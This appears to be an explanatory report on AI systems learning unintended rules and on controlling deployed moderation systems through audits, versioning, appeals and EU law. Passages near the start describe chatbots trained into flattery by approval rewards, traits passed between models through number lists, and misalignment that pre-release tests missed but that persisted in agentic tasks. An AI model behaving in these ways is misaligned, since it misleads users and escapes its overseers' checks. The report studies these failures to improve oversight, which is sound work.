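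The reason is partly mathematical. Let *d* be a small change to a model's weights that gives it a trait, and let *J* record how much each weight affects each output. The changed model's outputs differ from the original's by about *Jd*. If an unchanged copy learns to match these outputs, using squared error and a small step size *η*, its weights move by

*η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

The overlap between this movement and *d* is *η*|*Jd*|², which is never negative. Imitating the changed model on any subject therefore moves the copy towards the trait, or at least not away from it. This argument holds only if both models start from the same weights, and in the experiments the trait generally did not pass between models with different starting weights.

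The effect is real but easily disrupted. In one open model, Cloud and colleagues could transmit preferences for only some animals. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced the transfer largely to the few places where models with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

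### Unintended, but not plainly spurious

The developers intended none of these results, but "spurious correlation" describes them poorly. Flattery predicts approval, and probably will with new users too. Changing only the flattery in an answer can change its rating, so flattery also passes the causal test that the word "gay" usually fails in moderation. The correlation is spurious mainly in the sense that relying on it does harm, or that approval was a poor substitute for what OpenAI wanted.

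The insecure code is closer to underspecification. "Write flawed code" and "act against the user" both fit the 6,000 examples, and nothing in the data favours the narrower rule. The examples contain no misleading word to remove or balance. The lists of numbers are stranger, since they contain nothing about owls that a reader could recognise, and they may have no such effect on a different model.

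### Where the comparison with moderation weakens

A moderation classifier usually returns a score or a category, so its mistakes are easy to count once people agree on the labels. A chatbot's answers can go wrong in many ways, including length, tone, accuracy and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in a trained model's output, but acknowledge that the model could still exploit a cue that nobody measures.

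There is often no single correct answer to compare with, either. Moderators disagree about many posts, but they have a written rule to apply, and no comparable rule settles how warm a chatbot should be or which dialect it should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. A reward model that favours answers in standard English may therefore match what some of these speakers want, while taking the choice away from others.

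A language model with access to other software can also send messages, change files or run programs, and some of these actions are harder to reverse than the removal of a post. Testing a model in conversation may not show how it will behave when it can take such actions. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training appeared to work on prompts like those used in the training, but misalignment persisted in tasks where the model acted on its own.

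## What follows for controlling a deployed system

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, the tests that missed the misalignment were too similar to the training. The held-out comments used to test a toxicity classifier often have the same problem. Developers can write better tests, but testing before release cannot establish which rule a system has learned.

### Why testing before release is not enough

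Training examples usually fit more than one rule, and held-out data from the same source rarely includes enough posts that those rules would classify differently. Tests from other sources, such as *HateCheck*, help, but they only detect the wrong rules that somebody thought of. A classifier that handles seven group names correctly may still misclassify posts that mention an eighth or use a particular dialect, and nobody has a complete list of cues to test.

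The inputs can also change after deployment. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags every harmless post that names a small religious group, and such posts make up 0.1% of acceptable posts. The fault adds 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate, which few people would notice. If an earthquake hits the region where the group lives and harmless mentions rise to 2% of acceptable posts, the fault adds 2 percentage points, even though the model is the same. On a platform that retrains on its own decisions, the labels can also change, because the model influences which posts reviewers read.

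A good result before release therefore shows that a system handled the tested posts and probably doesn't depend on the tested cues, but not that it has learned the intended rule or will keep making good decisions. This doesn't mean that any particular system is faulty, but whoever runs one has to keep checking its decisions and be able to undo them. Early testing is still worthwhile because a fault is easiest to fix before it has affected anyone.

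### Better models, written policies and biased people

Better models reduce the problem. In the audit of five commercial services, swapping identity words affected OpenAI's scores least, and some recent guard models rarely react to alarming words in harmless questions. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), a Meta spokesman said the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations.

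Even if that is right, an average can improve while one group fares worse. If people made 100,000 mistakes, 2,000 of them affecting one group, the new tools could make 87,000, with 4,000 affecting that group. A company may also respond to better software by automating more. If it halves the false positive rate but has the software judge three times as many acceptable posts, it will wrongly remove 50% more posts.

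Written policies make checking easier, because an auditor can read the rule and compare the decisions with it. But the system still depends on learned rules, because a prompt only steers associations that the model already has. Three versions of LR-Guard made quite different decisions under the same instruction.

Changes to prompts also need the same checks as changes to models, because one edited sentence in a policy can affect every later decision, just as a new model can. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track versions of prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of models. They add that OpenAI's moderation service uses a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", though the model behind it may change.

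Human moderators are also biased. On Wikipedia, flags from a biased model narrowed one gap in how moderators treated different editors. Replacing software with people could therefore make matters worse, which is a reason to measure people's errors as well as the software's.

Human moderators' errors and a model's errors spread differently. If one in five moderators misreads a phrase from some dialect, they will wrongly remove about 2,000 of 10,000 harmless posts containing it. A model that has learned the same misreading may get all 10,000 wrong. But engineers can correct a model everywhere at once, which is much harder with thousands of moderators.

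Human bias is a bigger problem for auditing, because people decide which of the model's decisions count as errors. If auditors misread a dialect the same way the original raters did, they will approve the model's mistakes. Speakers of the dialect should therefore judge the posts written in it, without seeing what the model decided.

Using another model as the judge doesn't remove this difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the resulting models, so a model scored well for copying Perspective's errors.

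### Which failure each control catches

Each control catches some failures and misses others. The entries below follow from how each one works, and no experiment has compared all the controls.

| Control | What it catches or limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, numbered versions | Changes in behaviour caused by an update | Faults that every version shares |
| Trial run without action | Bad decisions on current posts, before they affect anyone | Faults in the code that carries out penalties |
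| Random audit sample | Errors that nobody reported, including missed violations | Very rare faults, and errors the auditors share |
| Error rates by group | Faults that an average hides | Groups that nobody listed |
| Reversible penalty | Harm from mistakes that somebody finds later | Mistakes that nobody finds |
| Human review before action | False flags that a reader can recognise | Violations the model never flagged |
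| Appeals | Wrong penalties whose targets object | Wrong penalties that people put up with |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Damage from an update that made things worse | Faults that the earlier version shares |

Several of these controls depend on keeping fixed versions of the model. Suppose a platform flags 1.0% of posts in May and 1.6% in June, and updated its model in between. To separate the effect of the update from the effect of changes in the posts, it needs to run the May model on the June posts. If the May model flags 1.1% of them, the update caused most of the rise, and if it flags 1.5%, changes in the posts did.

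Rolling back a model also requires having kept the earlier version. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in about 24 hours because it still had the previous model. But in moderation, restoring the old model doesn't restore the posts that the new model removed, and the new model's decisions may already be in the next training set. The platform needs a record of which version made each decision, so that it can reverse the withdrawn model's penalties and discard its labels.

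Measuring error rates by group requires knowing which posts relate to which group. Posts that mention a religion are fairly easy to find, but measuring errors by the author's race or religion means collecting or guessing sensitive facts about people. Hartmann and colleagues note a similar conflict between giving a moderation tool more context and protecting the privacy of the people most exposed to abuse.

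### The cost of checking

Suppose a platform wants to know whether its classifier wrongly flags 2% of one group's acceptable posts but only 1% of another's. The usual approximation for the number of acceptable posts to examine from each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if it does exist. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02,

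*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

One sample would contain about 23 wrongly flagged posts and the other about 46. Smaller gaps and lower error rates cost far more:

| False positive rates to tell apart | Acceptable posts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | About 100 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

This kind of monitoring therefore requires more posts as models improve. If a model's error rates fall to a tenth of what they were, finding out whether one group's rate is double another's takes about ten times as many posts.

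If only 1% of posts mention a group, auditors would have to sample about 230,000 posts at random to get 2,300 that mention it. They would do better to sample only from posts that mention the group. For eight groups, that is 18,400 posts, or roughly 300 hours of reading at a minute each. Running eight tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall risk at 5% with a standard correction raises the requirement to about 3,800 posts per group.

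A platform can measure false positives by reviewing fewer posts, because it already knows which posts its software flagged. Suppose each of two groups writes 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, and the classifier catches 900 of these in each group. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the first group's acceptable posts and 2% of the second's, it flags 1,890 posts from the first group and 2,880 from the second. Reading 100 randomly chosen flagged posts from each group would turn up about 52 mistakes in the first sample and 69 in the second. Applying those proportions to all the flagged posts gives false positive rates of about 1% and 2%, with a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

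Auditors can't reduce their reading this way when they look for missed violations. In this example, the classifier misses 100 violations in each group, or about one in every 980 unflagged posts, so an auditor would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged posts to find ten. Even an audit of false positives should include some unflagged posts, so that the auditors can't assume the classifier flagged every post they read.

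### Discord's bans over harmless images

In July 2026, users of the chat service Discord reported bans for posting chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventories. Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, said a bug had wrongly banned about 200 users over grid-like images and, since May, about 8,000 more over other harmless images, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. The company's support team put the larger figure at around 8,200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public acknowledgement to 7 July.

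Discord said its software compares uploads with known harmful material. Because this matching can produce false positives, an employee reviews whatever it flags. Discord had meant to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug banned the account instead. When reviewers cleared the account, the same bug kept the ban in place.

Nobody has documented that a model had learned to treat grids as a sign of abuse. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes two kinds of matching, one that compares fingerprints of images and one that uses a learned model to judge how similar two images are. Discord didn't identify which kind flagged the grids when it explained the bans. A forum user, donn, in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, blamed a collision in a "neural hash", a fingerprint computed by a neural network, but the Discord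 statement copied into the same post doesn't mention this. The workflow turned the false matches into lasting bans, regardless of what produced them.

Discord says the human review worked but made no difference. A trial run that only logged flags would probably have missed the bug too, because it would have imposed no penalties. Restoring an older version of the matching software would not have lifted the bans.

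A random sample of users would not have been much use either. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected at most about one in 24,000. A sample of 2,300 accounts would most likely have included none of them.

Discord could have caught the problem with a much simpler check, a daily count of accounts that its reviewers had cleared but that were still banned. That number should always be close to zero, but by July it was probably in the thousands. Discord says it has reinstated everyone affected, although Windows Central reports that a community note on X disputes this.

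### Meta's account bans

Many Facebook and Instagram users also complained of wrongful bans in 2026, but the causes are much less clear. The most detailed public document is *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. It concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta permanently disabled. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board agreed that this ban, the only one it examined, was justified.

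The moderation failure in this case was a missed violation. Meta did not review either threat promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. An audit of bans could not have found this mistake, because for a long time there was no ban.

The wider complaints come from more than 750 public comments that met the Board's terms. Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation material although they had never posted anything like it. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts. Many believed that software had both banned them and rejected their appeals. These comments are evidence that the complaint is widespread, but people chose whether to write, and the Board made no finding on what had caused their bans.

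Several causes could explain the bans. A classifier may have learned a misleading cue, software may have wrongly matched an image with known illegal material, or the workflow may have had a fault like Discord's. Some of the bans may have been correct. A hacker may also have posted something that did break the rules. Constantin describes an organiser of Juneteenth events whose accounts were seized by hackers and then deleted by Meta over alleged child exploitation material.

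Meta's spokesman also said that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that the *New York Times* had asked about. If so, the new tools didn't cause those bans, but his claim doesn't explain what the older tools reacted to. The Board's decision and the spokesman's reported remarks don't show how many bans were wrong, or whether a learned pattern caused any of them. To find out, investigators would need to know which system made each decision and what it had examined, and then have independent reviewers check a random sample of bans.

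The weaknesses in Meta's penalties and appeals are easier to establish. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The only restriction it imposes before a permanent ban is on live broadcasting, a feature available to users with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had restricted the account in this case ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and its owner kept breaking the rules. The Board suggests a read-only period during which the user can't post. That penalty would be more likely to affect the user's behaviour, and imposing it by mistake would do less damage than a mistaken ban.

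The Board says appeals are "not effective if they run the same decision through the same automated process". A fixed model normally returns the same score for the same input, so a second run adds almost nothing. The Board wants users to be able to explain their case in writing, which would give the reviewer new information. It also wants human review to have priority in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can lead to someone losing their account. The Board made no formal recommendations in this pilot case, so these are principles for the industry.

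### Perspective's unannounced updates

A website that used Perspective depended on a model that Jigsaw controlled and could change at any time. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce every one there, and it didn't let customers choose a version.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known test set, which halved the number of prompts labelled toxic. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public ranking of how toxic their output was. A website with a fixed threshold could have seen a similar change in how many comments it held back, without altering anything itself.

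The drop doesn't show whether the update was an improvement. The new version may have stopped flagging harmless text, or started missing abuse, or both. Someone with access to both versions could have read a few hundred of the prompts on which the two disagreed and judged which version was right more often.

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Until then, websites can run a replacement alongside Perspective and read the comments on which the two disagree. After that, they will have only saved Perspective scores for comparison. They shouldn't assume their old threshold will suit the replacement. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a set in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.7 from another classifier may mean something quite different.

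Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new research use models with public weights and clear version numbers. A website that keeps its own copy of such a model can prevent unannounced updates and return to an earlier version if a new one does worse. The website then has to maintain the model, because a frozen classifier will miss new slurs and coded language.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of these controls compulsory, and its AI Act contains a rule specifically about feedback loops.

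| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Online intermediaries, except micro and small enterprises that are not very large platforms | A report at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and any safeguards |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting services, including social networks | Clear and specific reasons to the affected user, including any use of automated means to find the content or take the decision |
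| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Online platforms, except most micro and small enterprises | Supervision of decisions on complaints by qualified staff, and no decisions based solely on automated means |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | High-risk AI systems that keep learning in use | Design that eliminates or reduces as far as possible the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs |

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires "indicators of the accuracy" without specifying which ones. A platform can comply by reporting overall accuracy, which means little when violations are rare. The article also doesn't require error rates by the group a post mentions. A platform could therefore comply even if its classifier wrongly flagged ten times as many harmless posts about one minority as about others.

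Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether a system is accurate, and that precision and recall are unlikely to appear in the ordinary reports. However, Trujillo and colleagues found recall figures in some platforms' reports for late 2025.

Article 17 requires platforms to tell users whether AI played a part in a decision, a disclosure that McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision*, asks of platforms everywhere. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), platforms must also submit anonymised copies of their statements to users to the central EU database. They don't have to disclose which cue a model relied on, so a user may learn that software detected hateful conduct but not that it reacted to the name of a religion.

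Article 20(6) applies to complaints and not to the original decision, so software may still remove a post by itself. It also leaves open how closely staff must look at each complaint. Constantin reports that Meta said in March 2026 it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. Within the EU, the rule limits AI's role in appeals. One banned user in the article runs her business from Portugal and received a rejection after a week. If the rule covered her complaint, qualified staff should have supervised that decision, but the article doesn't establish whether they did.

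The AI Act's rule comes closest to addressing the problem of a system that learns to repeat its own mistakes, but it does not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Even then, the rule will not cover ordinary content moderation. Annex III includes systems that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, but not systems that check posts against a platform's rules. For the largest platforms, the nearest existing duty is in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess systemic risks and consider how their moderation systems affect those risks, but doesn't mention feedback loops.
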